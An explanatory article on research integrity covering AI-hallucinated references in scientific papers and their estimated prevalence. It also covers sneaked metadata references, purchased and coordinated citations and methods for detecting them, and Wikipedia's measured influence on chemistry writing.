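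İlter's more careful software had a similar problem. Its first pass flagged 49 references as possible fabrications, but only five of these were fabricated, and it missed eight more. An editor can check the flagged references by hand or ask the authors for a copy of each flagged work.

### Whether the work supports the claim

The last step is to read the cited work. In the β amyloid literature that Greenberg studied, three papers cited a real study as confirming a claim that its data mostly contradicted. Checking that the study existed would not have caught them. Zhao and colleagues consider detecting such cases automatically an open problem. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations to real works are a bigger problem than citations to nonexistent ones.

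A checker can find the sentence with the citation, write down exactly what it claims, and look in the cited work for the same result, population and effect size. It makes sense to start with the references that the paper's conclusion depends on, then check a random sample of the rest. Even if all 30 references in a random sample support their claims, as many as 10% of the others could still fail to do so.

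### An estimate from 111 million references

Zhao and colleagues applied the automated steps to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of full-text biomedical articles.

| Source | Papers | References | Estimated nonexistent, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
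| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues extended these trends to the end of the year and estimated that the four sources gained 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025. The estimate depends heavily on PubMed Central, because that archive accounts for almost two thirds of the August total and its figure appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample.

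The percentages are lower than the raw share of unmatched references because some references were untraceable long before chatbots. Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid reference in 0.76% to 0.98% of AI and computer security conference papers each year from 2020 to 2024, and in 1.61% in 2025. Zhao and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline:

estimated nonexistent share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

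The share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022, then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. It rose more in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44. Most affected papers had only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by 0.1 points. This looks more like many authors failing to check a few AI suggestions than a small number of wholly fabricated papers.

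Moderators and reviewers stopped few nonexistent references. About 2.2% of the references in manuscripts that arXiv rejected were nonexistent, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts, but the accepted manuscripts still contained an estimated 78.8% of all nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained.

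The survival figure may be somewhat too high, because some unmatched references are to real works that the database searches missed, and authors have no reason to delete those. If half of the unmatched references were real and 98% of those survived, about 73% of the invented ones would have survived, so journals would still have missed most of them.

### Why an excess cannot identify a fake

Suppose 500 of every 100,000 references were unmatched before 2023 and 770 are unmatched now. The excess is 270, or 0.27% of all references. Each unmatched reference has a 35% chance (270 in 770) of being one of the new fakes, so someone who picked one at random and accused its author would be wrong almost two times in three. Estimates of AI use from word frequencies also give an overall rate and can't reliably identify individual cases.

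The baseline could also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Recent papers cite recent works, which databases may not have indexed yet, and authors may cite more regional journals than they used to. Such changes are unlikely to explain the whole rise, given its link with AI-style writing, but they could explain part of it.

### An audit of individual references

Maxim Topaz and colleagues instead classified references one by one, in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they examined 2.5 million papers added to PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. Their software compared each reference with the PubMed record for its identifier. If the two didn't match, it searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classified the reference as fabricated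 if none of them listed it.

Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 were fabricated, and these appeared in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Review articles had a 57% higher rate than other papers, which is worrying because other authors reuse the reference lists in reviews.

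About 91% of the references that the software classified as fabricated really were, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may be real. Practical Neurology notes that the team did not measure how many fakes the software missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out a lot of detail about the methods, including how the team corrected errors.

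*Nature* and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, worked on a smaller scale but checked results by hand. Naddaf and Quill report that the two organizations screened about 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers from five large publishers, and checked the 100 most suspicious. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist, 22 were false alarms, and 13 remained unclear. At a rate of 65 in 4,000, more than 110,000 of the year's seven million or so publications would contain an invalid reference. Allowing only for chance, the range is about 86,000 to 141,000. The true number may be higher because a few hundred more publications in the sample carried some risk and nobody checked them by hand.

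### Why the two large studies disagree

Two studies estimated the share of fabricated references in the biomedical archive PubMed Central. Topaz and colleagues found that 0.004% of the references they checked were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' estimate was 0.27%, about 65 times as high.

Dates explain a small part of the gap. The 0.004% is an average that includes 2023, when fakes were rare. By the end of 2025, Topaz and colleagues were finding 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is

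51.3 ÷ (10,000 × 39) ≈ 0.013%

which reduces the gap to about 21-fold.

The choice of references probably explains much more. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so a reference to it could carry one only if a language model invented the number, or if an author or a publisher's software attached another paper's number. Most fakes are therefore likely to be in the excluded group.

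Both studies can be right only if most of the nonexistent references are among those without an identifier, which Topaz and colleagues excluded. At Zhao and colleagues' rate, about 270 of every 100,000 references from late 2025 would not exist. Topaz and colleagues would have checked 77,000 of those references and found about 10 of the nonexistent ones. The other 260 would have to be among the 23,000 without an identifier, or about 1.1% of that group. Somebody could test this by checking 1,000 such references by hand. If both studies are right, about 11 of them should not exist.

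The studies also counted different things. Zhao and colleagues counted any rise in unmatched titles, which may include real works that the databases missed. Topaz and colleagues counted only references that passed several filters for removing false alarms, so they probably missed some fakes. The hand-checked *Nature* sample suggests that their count is much too low. At least 1.6% of the 2025 publications in that sample had an invalid reference, about seven times the one in 458 that Topaz and colleagues reported for that year. The comparison is rough because the *Nature* sample covered all subjects, not only biomedicine. The *Nature* figure is also just below the range found by Zhao and colleagues, who reported that the share of papers with a nonexistent reference had grown by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the archive.

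### Who gets the credit

Language models tend to credit their invented works to researchers who are more published and cited than usual. Zhao and colleagues matched the author names in nonexistent arXiv references to real researchers where they could. These researchers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in real references from the same month and field.

Invented references probably have little direct effect on the canon. They usually add nothing to any real paper's citation count, and they make up less than half a percent of all references on arXiv. The real references in the same papers could matter more, because authors who accepted one invented suggestion probably accepted some genuine ones too. Zhao and colleagues compared these real references with those in papers from the same month and subfield with equally long reference lists, and found that they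 also leaned towards prolific and highly cited authors. If AI suggestions are the cause, they strengthen the existing canon in a way that checking whether references exist cannot detect.

Inexperience is another possible cause. The people who cited nonexistent works had 62% fewer earlier publications on arXiv than comparable authors. Newcomers may cite famous names with or without AI, and the comparison of real references didn't match papers by author experience. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who adopted AI cited slightly less famous work than before. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because careless users may differ from users in general, but the evidence that AI shifts credit to prominent authors is only suggestive.

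### References that exist only in the metadata

Sneaked references appear only in the publisher's metadata, whereas readers can see nonexistent references and most purchased citations in the paper itself. In *Sneaked references* (2023), Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues describe discovering the practice through a paper that had 107 citations but only 62 downloads less than two months after publication. Google Scholar listed no citations for it, and the papers that supposedly cited it didn't mention it. In three journals from one publisher, at least 5,978 of the 65,836 references registered with Crossref were sneaked, and they mainly benefited two authors.

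The simplest way to look for sneaked references is to compare the number of printed references with the number registered. One article had seven printed references and 47 at Crossref, so 40 were extra. The method is less reliable with databases that draw on Crossref. One of these, Dimensions, had 13 references for the same article. All 13 were sneaked and the seven genuine ones were missing, but comparing the totals would suggest only six extra references.

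*Detection of metadata manipulations* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025) reports a later case, in which the records of 2,782 papers contained 80,205 sneaked references, all to the journal that had published those papers. One paper gained 6,059 of them, and OpenAlex credited it with about 1,800 citations. There was no reason to think its authors were responsible.

Comparing list lengths overstated the total in this case by 7% because the extraction software had skipped some entries in the printed lists. Searching the paper's full text for each registered reference worked better. This can still fail if a page header interrupts a reference in the extracted text, or if the publisher registered DOIs without the wording of the references.

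Besançon and colleagues also tried to screen 47 million papers by comparing the lengths of their registered and extracted reference lists. The registered list was noticeably longer for about 4.2 million papers, but they couldn't tell manipulation from extraction errors or references in supplementary files. The comparison is therefore best for investigating a journal that already looks suspicious, for example because a new paper has more citations than downloads or gets nearly all its citations from one source.

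Extra references can also have innocent causes. One journal, now inactive, registered exactly 155 references for every article, apparently because somebody kept pasting each new list over the beginning of an old one. The data alone weren't enough to show whether the publisher behind the 80,205 references had acted deliberately. Crossref asked the publisher for an explanation, concluded from the replies that it had intended to manipulate the record, and began revoking its membership.

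### How an invented work gets an index record

Google Scholar lists some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. When a paper cites an invented title, it may create an entry with that title, the supposed authors and a count of one citation. A second author who searches for the title will find the entry and may take it as proof that the work exists. If that author cites it too, the count rises to two and the entry looks more convincing to the next person.

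Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have increased steeply since 2024 in all four of their sources. Their method accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so it would have missed an invented work that had already spread. Xu and colleagues found one supposed journal article that a consistent group of researchers cited but that appeared only as a Google Scholar citation record. Its volume and page numbers didn't fit the journal's archives, but it may have been an internal document that outsiders couldn't obtain rather than an invention.

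Copying can spread an error widely. Sixteen papers at three leading AI conferences cited a real paper on image recognition under the same wrong title, and Google Scholar showed 220 citations to that version. Xu and colleagues traced the wrong title to the "cite" button of a reviewing website. In their survey of researchers, 41.5% said they copied ready-made references without checking them, and 76.7% of the 30 reviewers said they didn't check reference lists thoroughly.

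The sixteen papers show how errors spread, but the work they cited was real. Nobody has yet documented a completely invented work becoming central to a field. To avoid helping that happen, a checker should accept an index entry as proof that a work exists only if it leads to the work itself, a DOI record with matching details, or the journal's own table of contents.

### When a fake reference warrants retraction

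Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers that Topaz and colleagues identified, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). People disagree about what publishers should do. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of leading medical journals, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. In their view, authors are responsible for everything in a paper, and retractions would make others check more carefully. A fake reference also shows that the authors cited something they hadn't read, which is a reason to doubt the rest of their work.

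David Resnik, a research ethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks whether a nonexistent reference counts as misconduct should depend on what the reference does in the paper. He and Hosseini argue in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that citations sometimes serve as data. If a systematic review includes a trial that never took place, its authors have in effect fabricated a result, whereas a nonexistent reference in an introduction may not affect the findings. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, says that misconduct requires intent and that it is up to the authors' institution to decide whether misconduct occurred.

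Topaz also considers retraction right when fake references are central to a paper's conclusions. One surgical paper in the audit had 18 fabricated references out of 30, but 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. For these, Topaz thinks a public correction may be enough if the references are incidental. A dentistry journal issued a correction of this kind in March 2026, after one of its papers cited a garbled version of a real preprint. An author blamed the error on a suggestion from ChatGPT.

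An editor can apply the milder rule by removing the fake reference and checking whether the paper's conclusion still has support. A paper with many fake references needs a full investigation, even if each one looks incidental. The strict rule is simpler and probably a stronger deterrent, but it makes a mistaken flag much more harmful. If journals had retracted all 2,810 papers without checking them by hand, they could have retracted about 250 whose references were all real, judging by the audit's 9% error rate.

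## Finding bought and coordinated citations

A reference can point to a real work and still be in a paper only because somebody paid for it. Researchers have known since 2010 how easily manipulated citations reach Google Scholar. That year the computer scientist Cyril Labbé invented an author named Ike Antkare and posted about 100 computer-generated nonsense papers that cited one another. Antkare soon had an h-index of 94 and ranked among the most cited scientists. In an experiment published in 2014, Emilio Delgado López-Cózar, Nicolás Robinson-García and Daniel Torres-Salinas put six fake documents online, each citing the same 129 papers by their own research group. Google Scholar credited the group with 774 new citations.

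### Whether the weakness remains

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news, which they attributed to an invented author at an invented university. They posted the papers on three preprint sites, but couldn't meet arXiv's requirements for new accounts. Google Scholar credited the author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, the same figures 20 papers would produce if each cited the other 19 (20 × 19 = 380). Some of the citations were to papers that didn't exist.

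One site deleted the papers after two weeks, but their citations stayed on Google Scholar. The same thing seems to happen outside experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues examined five real authors with suspicious citation records and found that 32% of the papers citing those authors had disappeared from their host sites. Investigators should therefore save a copy of every citing paper before contacting anyone.

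ResearchGate, a site where researchers post their work, keeps its own citation counts. Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025), in *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation*, posted one AI-generated paper there that included a note saying it was an experiment. The citation counts of the suspect papers it cited rose within 24 hours. Because they posted only one paper, they couldn't rule out other causes.

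*Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* (Richardson, 2025) reports that Google Scholar had done little about the problem by May 2025. It had taken less than a week to remove the citations of Larry, a cat whose profile had made the news. But it was still counting citations from fake papers a year after investigators had shown that customers bought those citations. PhilPapers, a philosophy index, removed two fake journals soon after Richardson wrote about them, which shows that an index can act when its operators choose to. The fake SSRN preprints described earlier came to light in 2026 through a Google Scholar alert, which suggests that the weakness remains.

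### An undercover purchase

Citation counts on Google Scholar matter because committees use them. Ibrahim and colleagues emailed more than 30,000 faculty members at ten leading universities, and 574 replied. Most respondents said they considered citations when judging candidates, and over 60% of those who did relied mainly on Google Scholar. The exact percentages are not very reliable because the response rate was under 2%, and people who care about citation counts may have been more likely to answer.

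The researchers then collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles and looked for sudden jumps in citations. They kept authors with at least 10 publications and 200 citations whose count had grown at least tenfold in a single year, if that year supplied at least a quarter of their total. This left 1,016 people. For 114 of them, at least one paper cited their work 18 times or more, which is extremely rare.

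The researchers compared five of the most extreme cases with authors of similar age, field and output. In the year when their citations peaked, 96% of the suspicious authors' citations were missing from Scopus, which indexes only journals it has selected, compared with 43% for the others. The researchers also read the ten papers that cited each suspicious author most. Of these 50 papers, 18 listed the author's work in their references but never cited it in the text. A hiring committee can make the same check in a few minutes by opening the papers that cite a candidate most and searching for the candidate's name.

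Through one account that hosted such papers, the researchers found a company selling citations. Posing as their invented author, they bought 50 citations for $300. The citations appeared in five papers, four after 33 days and one after 40. Four of the papers were in the same special issue of a journal that mainly covers chemistry, though the invented author wrote about fake news. All five also cited the same 18 works by another author, so the papers apparently served other customers too. Between 69% and 100% of the references in each paper were never cited in the text.

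The purchase proves that citations are for sale, but not that any of the 114 authors bought theirs. Even a small order can change an h-index. The surgeon in the first section had six papers and an h-index of 4. Five more citations to each paper would raise the h-index to 6 and cost $180 at $6 per citation.

### Papers with identical reference lists

Sellers who fill many orders at once tend to paste the same references into several papers. Software can detect this overlap because authors working independently seldom choose the same works. If two authors each cite 30 works at random out of 1,000 relevant ones, they will share 30 × 30 ÷ 1,000 = 0.9 references on average. With only 100 relevant works, they will share about nine. In practice, authors favour famous works and so overlap more, but two independent lists of 30 should almost never match completely.

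To use this method, an investigator matches each reference to a unique record, so that differences in spelling don't matter, and groups the papers whose lists are identical. The next step is to count how many citations each cited author receives from these groups and divide by that author's total:

share from groups = citations from papers in identical-list groups ÷ all citations to the author

A well-known author may appear in a few groups because a seller added famous works as camouflage, but the share will be small.

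*Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) examines five ResearchGate accounts that seemed to belong to citation sellers and had 2,988 papers between them. The investigation began when a member of the team found a paper on Google Scholar that falsely named them as an author. Among the accounts' papers, the team found 240 groups with identical reference lists. These groups supplied 224 of one author's 436 ResearchGate citations (51%) and 22 of another's 27 (81%).

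These shares are strong grounds for an inquiry, but they don't prove that the authors paid. The accounts had also uploaded older papers that looked genuine, apparently to claim credit for them, so a person may appear in an author list alongside a seller without knowing it. ResearchGate loads its pages in stages, and the researchers captured only about a quarter of the references and citations. They probably missed some bought citations, and may have grouped papers whose full lists differ in the entries they didn't capture.

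A comparison with physics shows how easily missing references cause false alarms. Erdoğan and colleagues ran the same search on almost 35,000 papers in high energy physics, a collection with no known citation sellers, and found 309 groups, or about 9 per 1,000 papers, compared with 80 per 1,000 in the ResearchGate collection. The physics data include a reference only if the cited paper is also in the collection. Two papers that each cite ten works can therefore appear to have identical reference lists if they share the only two works in the collection, even if their other eight references are all different. Most of the physics groups were indeed small, with few citing papers or few shared references.

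The raw number of groups therefore means little. A sensible screen would use complete reference lists, require perhaps ten shared references, and exclude corrections, duplicate versions and papers that one team published as a series. The figure of 80 per 1,000 also does not describe ResearchGate as a whole, because the researchers started from accounts they already suspected.

Changing a single reference defeats an exact match. Ibrahim and colleagues used a looser test on the journal that had supplied most of the citations they bought. They linked any two papers that shared a reference, looked for authors who appeared at least ten times in several reference lists within a cluster, and checked by hand whether those lists cited the same set of works. They found 11 suspicious authors. Eight papers cited the same 33 works by one of them. Partial overlap now needs more careful interpretation because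 language models often favour the same papers. It is more suspicious when the shared references keep benefiting the same few people and have nothing to do with the subject.

### Authors with many citations from few papers

Another method needs only a list of who cites an author and how often. Ibrahim and colleagues define an author's c²-index as the largest number n such that n papers each cite the author at least n times. They multiply it by the share of the author's citations that come from those papers:

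adjusted c²-index = c²-index × (citations from papers citing the author at least n times ÷ all citations to the author)

Suppose that 20 papers cite a researcher at least 20 times each, and together supply 450 of the researcher's 1,500 citations. The c²-index is 20 and the share is 30%, so the adjusted index is 20 × 30% = 6. A famous pioneer might have a c²-index of 40, but if those 40 papers supply only 2,000 of 50,000 citations, the adjusted index is 40 × 4% = 1.6. Multiplying by the share protects people whose work is so central that specialists cite much of it at once.

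The researchers calculated the index for scientists with at least 100 citations in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that Microsoft has since discontinued. The adjusted index was at least 2 for 14,441 scientists and at least 5 for 485. No Nobel laureate scored above 2, while four scientists known from public scandals scored above 5. An editor can't tell from these four cases how many of the 485 are innocent. One of the four was known for extreme self-citation, so the index evidently counts self-citations. Someone who writes long reviews of their own research programme could therefore score highly without arranging citations with anyone.

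The index also misses small purchases. The undercover order brought 50 citations from five papers, about ten from each. For an author with 500 citations in total, such an order would produce a c²-index of 5, a share of 10% and an adjusted index of 0.5, far below any level that would attract attention.

Coordinated citations can also come from honest authors. *Gaming the peer review system*, by Oviedo-García, Aquarius and Bishop, describes a suspected "review mill" in gynaecological oncology, in which reviewers submitted near-identical reports that told authors to cite particular papers. Reviewers in such networks typically ask for citations to their own work. An author who wants to be published may comply, which adds only a few citations to an otherwise normal list, so neither reference lists nor the c²-index would reveal much. Editors have better evidence because they can search the journal's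 review reports for repeated sentences and for the works each reviewer asked authors to cite.

### Journals that exceed the expected number of citations

Journals in the same field naturally cite one another, so a high count between two of them may mean nothing. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, deal with this by comparing each count with a null model, which estimates how many citations to expect if nothing unusual is going on. Their method, CIDRE, has five steps:

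1. For a given year, count the citations from each journal to every other journal's papers of the previous two years, the ones that affect the impact factor.
2. Sort the journals into blocks with similar citing habits, which roughly correspond to fields, and calculate the expected number of citations for each pair.
3. Call a pair's citations excessive if they are far above the expected number and if more than half of all citations from the first journal to the second go to those two years.
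4. Calculate what share of each journal's outgoing citations are excessive (its donor score) and what share of its incoming ones are (its recipient score).
5. Remove every journal with both scores below 15%, recalculate, and repeat until no more drop out. Connected journals that remain form a suspect group if they exchange at least 50 citations.

The expected number for a pair is

expected = (citations the donor makes × citations the recipient receives × citations from the donor's block to the recipient's) ÷ (citations the donor's block makes × citations the recipient's block receives)

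Suppose both journals are in the same block. The block makes 60,000 citations and receives 60,000, of which 50,000 stay inside it. The donor makes 3,000 citations and the recipient receives 600. The expected number of citations from the donor to the recipient is 3,000 × 600 × 50,000 ÷ (60,000 × 60,000) = 25. If the donor cites the recipient 200 times, chance is not a credible explanation. Those 200 citations make up 33% of the recipient's total.

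The method found 184 groups among 48,821 journals between 2010 and 2019, with about four journals in each. These included 12 of the 22 groups that the owners of the Journal Citation Reports, now Clarivate, had suspended for trading citations. The method detected ten of the 12 before their suspension. Three standard methods for finding clusters in networks found none of the 22.

CIDRE did much worse on later cases. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, ran it on open data and found none of 15 pairs that Clarivate had named for 2018 to 2023. Some donors' references were missing from the data, but the method can also miss a pair when the excessive citations are a small share of all the citations the donor gives. In the worked example, the 200 citations are 33% of what the recipient gets but only 6.7% of what the donor gives. Unless the donor also receives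 excessive citations, step 5 removes it for scoring below 15%. The recipient then has no donor left in the group, so it drops out too. In one real pair, excessive citations made up 83% of the recipient's total and 5.7% of the donor's. Lowering the donor's threshold didn't help, because it merged unrelated journals into groups of hundreds or thousands.

Mohasel Arjomandi therefore dropped the grouping step and flagged any journal with at least 50 excessive citations if these made up at least 15% of its total. This test flagged 10 of 28 journals (36%) that Clarivate had listed for citation stacking, compared with 7% of unlisted journals of similar size. It sometimes flagged journals before Clarivate listed them, including one that it flagged every year from 2016 to 2020 and that Clarivate first listed for 2023. But it flagged about 1,000 of the 29,611 journals, and Clarivate had listed only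 about 1% of these for stacking. Clarivate surely misses some cases, but with this record the test can only suggest which journals to investigate.

An editor can get much of the benefit with a spreadsheet. A simple rule caught 7 of the 28 by flagging any journal that received at least 50 citations from one other journal, if these were at least 15% of its total. The difference between 7 and 10 could be chance. The two rules flagged partly different journals, so it makes sense to run both.

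A clean result is harder to interpret than a flag, because the citations that would raise a flag may be missing from the data. The self-citation share calculated from open data came within ten percentage points of Clarivate's figure for 36 of the 50 journals whose reference lists were available, but for none of the seven whose lists were missing. Several donor journals in Clarivate's cases had no references in the data because their publishers don't deposit them. Before clearing a journal, an auditor should check that the database includes reference lists from the journals likely to cite it.

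### Innocent reasons for dense citing

Many of the groups that CIDRE finds have ordinary explanations. In 2017, two crystallography journals supplied 594 citations to one paper in a third journal, because they required authors who used a certain program to cite the paper that described it. Without those citations, the third journal's impact factor would have been 22% lower. In small fields with low citation counts, a bibliography compiled by one librarian can look like the work of a citation cartel. A journal about Keats and Shelley prints an annual bibliography, and the one for 2015 ran to 42 pages, 40 of them references. It supplied 119 citations to seven literature journals, whose impact factors would otherwise have been at least 57% lower.

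Databases can also create such patterns. A biodiversity service registers each download of its data with a list of the works the data came from. Mohasel Arjomandi calculated that if an analyst counted these lists as papers, they would supply 99.8% of the citations behind one taxonomy journal's 2020 impact factor.

Some cases remain unclear even after inspection. In 2019, two surgical journals required authors to cite a guideline on reporting cases, and this produced 483 citations to the journal that had published it. Authors had a good reason to follow the guideline. But 79 people sat on the editorial boards of both the publishing journal and one of the two citing journals, and a new version of the guideline appeared just as the previous one became too old to count towards the impact factor. Kojaku and colleagues leave open whether anyone planned this.

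Researchers in small fields also cite each other more. *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis, 2026) matched 9,431 authors who publish mainly in low-impact journals with equally productive authors in high-impact ones. The first group cited their co-authors 6.7 times as often and returned citations 4.7 times as often, though the rates of co-author citation were low in both groups, at 0.4% and 0.06%. The researchers matched authors only within five broad subject areas, so they may have paired someone who studies a regional crop disease with someone in a huge field like cancer genetics. A specialist with twenty colleagues in the world has few other people to cite. Spanakis and colleagues state that their labels don't imply misconduct.

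An investigator can try to separate these causes from an arrangement by reading the sentences around the citations. Authors who use a program usually name it in their methods, whereas bought references are often unrelated to the text or never mentioned in it. Timing also helps, because a small field's habits change slowly, while purchased citations tend to arrive in a burst. Mohasel Arjomandi found another sign in flagged pairs of journals, where the citing and cited papers had less similar titles than in comparable pairs, even though more of the flagged pairs belonged to the same block.

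### Citations among flagged cancer papers

The most detailed evidence that paper mills supply citations along with manuscripts comes from a group led by the statistician Adrian Barnett at the Queensland University of Technology. The group posted a preprint in May 2026 and published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October. They examined 33,159 papers from 2012 to 2023 in 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals, using the text classifier that Scancar and colleagues had used on cancer research. The classifier flagged 4,085 papers (12.3%), and these appeared in all but one of the journals, according to 许 (2026) in *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍*.

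Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that in the first one to three years after publication, flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations than the others but had fewer readers and online views. Most of their citations came from other flagged papers, and they mostly cited flagged papers themselves. Barnett thinks that customers who buy a mill paper are also buying a high citation count.

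The effect on journals was also large. 许 reports that flagged papers accounted for 57% of the citations to two of the journals and may have raised the two-year citation rate of one, the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*, by 10% to 21% a year. These figures can't measure the same thing, because removing 57% of a journal's citations would leave 43% of its original rate, which means those citations had raised the rate by 133%. The 10% to 21% estimate probably allows for the citations that ordinary papers would have earned in the same journal. The publisher is reviewing the findings and declined to comment on its journals' impact factors in the meantime.

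Adam Day, who founded a company that analyses research data for publishers, objected that the classifier also flags genuine papers and that nobody knows how this affected the results. Barnett replied that the 4,085 probably include some real studies, but that with so many papers this wouldn't change the overall trends.

The reply is right if the mistakes are random. Suppose 30% of the flagged papers are honest and receive the same number of citations as unflagged ones. If flagged papers as a whole receive 1.5 times as many, the mill papers among them must receive r times as many, where

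0.7 × r + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5

so r is about 1.7. Random mistakes therefore hide part of the gap, and the true one would be larger.

However, a large sample doesn't help if the classifier's mistakes are biased. It may flag honest papers because they are on the fashionable genes that mills also write about. Such papers would attract many early citations and cite one another. Comparing flagged and unflagged papers on the same gene from the same year would test for this. The low readership is harder to explain this way, because a fashionable subject should bring more readers as well as more citations. But researchers in some countries may read papers through services that the readership counts leave out. The university's own announcement, QUT's *Suspicious citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop* (2026), uses the phrase "likely manipulation", which seems about right.

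### Metrics or beliefs

A bought citation raises an author's count as soon as an index records it, but it changes what a field believes only if people outside the ring read the cited paper, trust it and build on it. The evidence so far mostly points to inflated counts. Customers order citations by quantity, and sellers place them in papers on unrelated subjects, often without mentioning the cited work in the text, so a reader could hardly learn anything from them.

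The cancer study also suggests that most outsiders never took an interest in the flagged papers. If early citations had attracted genuine ones through preferential attachment, these papers should have kept their lead after the mill moved on. Instead, the gap was widest in the first years and then shrank. This evidence isn't conclusive, because flagged papers may also go out of date faster than others. Similarly, the authors in low-impact journals whom Spanakis and colleagues studied cited each other heavily but were far less central in the wider citation network than their matched counterparts.

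Nobody has measured the effect on outsiders directly. Erdoğan and colleagues plan to count how often legitimate authors cite the fake papers they found. A newcomer who follows the most cited work in a narrow subject full of mill papers may read little besides those papers.

Some suspect papers reach people outside the ring. McIntosh (2026), in *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, followed nearly 2,000 papers from a network that sold authorship. Policy documents cited 57 of them (about 3%), clinical guidelines cited 12 (0.6%) and patents cited 480 (about 24%). McIntosh concludes that questionable papers are as likely as others to influence policy and practice. These figures don't show whether the papers' citation counts helped them get noticed, since the people who cited them may have found them by searching for a topic. A guideline can also cite a study without relying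 on it. To find out whether one of the 12 papers cited in guidelines changed medical advice, a reader has to check whether the recommendation would stand without it.

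## Checking encyclopedias, reviews and clinical guidelines

Few doctors or students read the studies behind a clinical guideline or encyclopedia article, so one sentence in these summaries can reach more people than any of the papers it rests on. Researchers also use summaries to guide their next papers, as they did with a few reviews in the β amyloid literature. Someone who wants to change what people in a field believe may therefore achieve more by altering one review or encyclopedia page than by publishing another paper.

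### A randomised test of Wikipedia's influence

Thompson and Hanley, in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested whether an encyclopedia can change scientific writing. They compared wording rather than counting citations, because only about 0.01% of scientific articles cite Wikipedia. They paid chemistry PhD students $100 an article to write 43 articles on graduate-level topics that Wikipedia lacked. In January 2015 they uploaded a randomly chosen half and held back the rest.

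They then scored how closely the vocabulary of each article matched that of papers in 50 chemistry journals. A score of 0% means no words in common, and 100% means the same words in the same proportions. They compared papers from the six months before the upload with papers from a six-month period that began three months after it:

effect = change in similarity to uploaded articles − change in similarity to held-back articles

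Similarity to the held-back articles fell by 0.077 percentage points as the field's vocabulary drifted. Similarity to the uploaded articles rose by 0.041 points, so the effect was about 0.12 points. According to Thompson and Hanley's simulations, this is equivalent to changing one meaningful word in 830, or about five words in a typical paper. The effect was clear in introductions, results and conclusions, but not in methods. Wikipedia seems to have influenced how chemists described their field rather than which experiments they did, although most chemists would have planned their experiments before the upload.

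The evidence on citations is weaker. Papers listed as references in the uploaded articles received about 21% more citations than those in the held-back articles, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or negative. Papers that already had many citations seemed to gain most from the page views, so Wikipedia may mostly strengthen the existing canon.

The experiment compared almost 900,000 pairs of articles and papers, but it randomized only 43 articles. A second round, with 45 econometrics articles, drew too few readers for a useful test. The articles were also accurate, so the result doesn't show that a false one would last long enough to have the same influence. Chemists who pick up a phrase from an article also haven't necessarily changed their minds.

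Thompson and Hanley also compared Wikipedia articles with other kinds of publication, this time without randomisation. The wording of later papers moved towards new review articles somewhat more than towards new Wikipedia articles, and hardly at all towards ordinary papers. This fits the idea that summaries have more influence than single papers, but people tend to write reviews about subjects that are already growing.

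### How Wikipedia handles a suspect edit

An edit to most Wikipedia pages is public as soon as someone saves it. It appears on the watchlists of editors who follow the page and in a list of recent changes, where volunteers look for problems and software undoes obvious vandalism. Other volunteers review new articles.

Anyone who doubts an edit can undo it. If the editor who made it restores it, the two are supposed to settle the dispute on the article's discussion page, and they can ask a wider group of editors whether a source is reliable. Editors can blacklist a website to stop people from linking to it. They can also nominate a whole article for deletion, which usually starts a discussion of about a week before an administrator deletes or keeps it. The page history records every edit and the account that made it, so an investigator can check whether the same few accounts keep adding one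 author's work.

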